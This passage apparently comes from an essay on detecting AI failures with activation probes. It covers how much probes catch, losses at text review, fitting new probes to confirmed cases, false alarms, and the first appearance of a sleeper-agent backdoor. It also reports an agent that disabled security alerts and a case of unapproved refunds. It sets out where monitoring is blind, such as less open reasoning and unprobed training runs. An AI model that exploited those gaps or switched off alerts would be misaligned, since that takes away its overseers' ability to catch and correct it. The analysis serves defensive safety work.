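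It isn't clear that probes are ready for live monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes scored better when the models' reasoning was left in the conversation, which suggests that shorter or less open reasoning would make probes somewhat worse. The probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested caught only about 40% of the harmful cases in which the written reasoning conflicted with the final answer.

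Detections can also be lost after a probe flags them. In OpenAI's system, a probe can raise a case, but a reviewer that reads text decides whether it goes further. Suppose a probe flags 90% of a type of harmful event. If the reviewer confirms 80% of these when the model's reasoning is open, 72% of the events reach an investigator. If it confirms only 40% when the reasoning is uninformative, 36% do, even though the probe works equally well. A developer could send the strongest probe alarms directly to an investigator with access to network logs, but would need a threshold that very few harmless cases exceed. Frontier training runs and internal Codex use skip the probes, so their monitoring relies entirely on the text and the logs.

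### Updating the detectors

Once reviewers confirm a case, developers can fit a probe to it and look for earlier cases. If they have kept the transcripts and the model's weights, they can rerun months of old text through the model and apply the new probe to the activations. Anthropic records all its reinforcement learning runs and most of its evaluations, so it can at least search the transcripts. OpenAI can't search as far back for customers who don't allow it to store their data.

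Updating the probes greatly reduces missed events when a failure recurs. Suppose a failure would occur 200 times a year and the existing probes never respond to it. Random review at 4% would catch about 8 events and miss 192. If the developers instead fit a new probe as soon as they catch the first event, and that probe leads to a catch 90% of the time, they would miss about 24 events before the update and 18 after it, or 42 in total.

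That assumes the later events resemble the first. A probe fitted to one case may learn only that case's wording or task, and developers with a single example have nothing left to test it on. OpenAI's auditor agents can help by producing variations, but the fixed tests from their work cover only failures that have already appeared.

Each new detector also adds false alarms. If a company adds 50 probes over time and each flags a different 0.1% of harmless traffic, the reviewer has to read another 5% of that traffic. Further training can make old probes unreliable, so developers have to keep checking all 50.

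When a monitor flags an example during training, OpenAI keeps it in training and leaves the model's reward unchanged, because penalising flagged behaviour could teach the model to hide it. A failure may therefore persist for a while after OpenAI finds it, which makes the updated detector more important.

Some failures are first discovered without any detector. In January 2026, OpenAI described a method in which a reasoning model searches real conversations for signs that the user was badly served, including subtle reactions from users who don't realise anything is wrong. This could reveal the unapproved refunds, since customers would complain when the money didn't arrive. It won't work for an agent that runs overnight with no user present, or for damage that nobody notices until much later.

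A failure OpenAI disclosed shows how probes for bad intent can miss an unfamiliar case. A user had told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts. It apparently thought it was following instructions, so a probe for deception or sabotage would have had little to detect. Now that OpenAI knows of the case, it can test for it and watch for similar ones.

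The first case gets none of these benefits. When a dormant structure acts for the first time, the only detectors running are those developers fitted to other dangers or to records of normal operation. They may respond, as the defection probes did to the sleeper agents' backdoor, but nobody can measure their recall on that structure in advance. If they don't respond, only random review can catch the event, and it will probably miss it or come too late to prevent the damage. Limits on the agent's access still apply, as does a requirement that a person approve irreversible actions.
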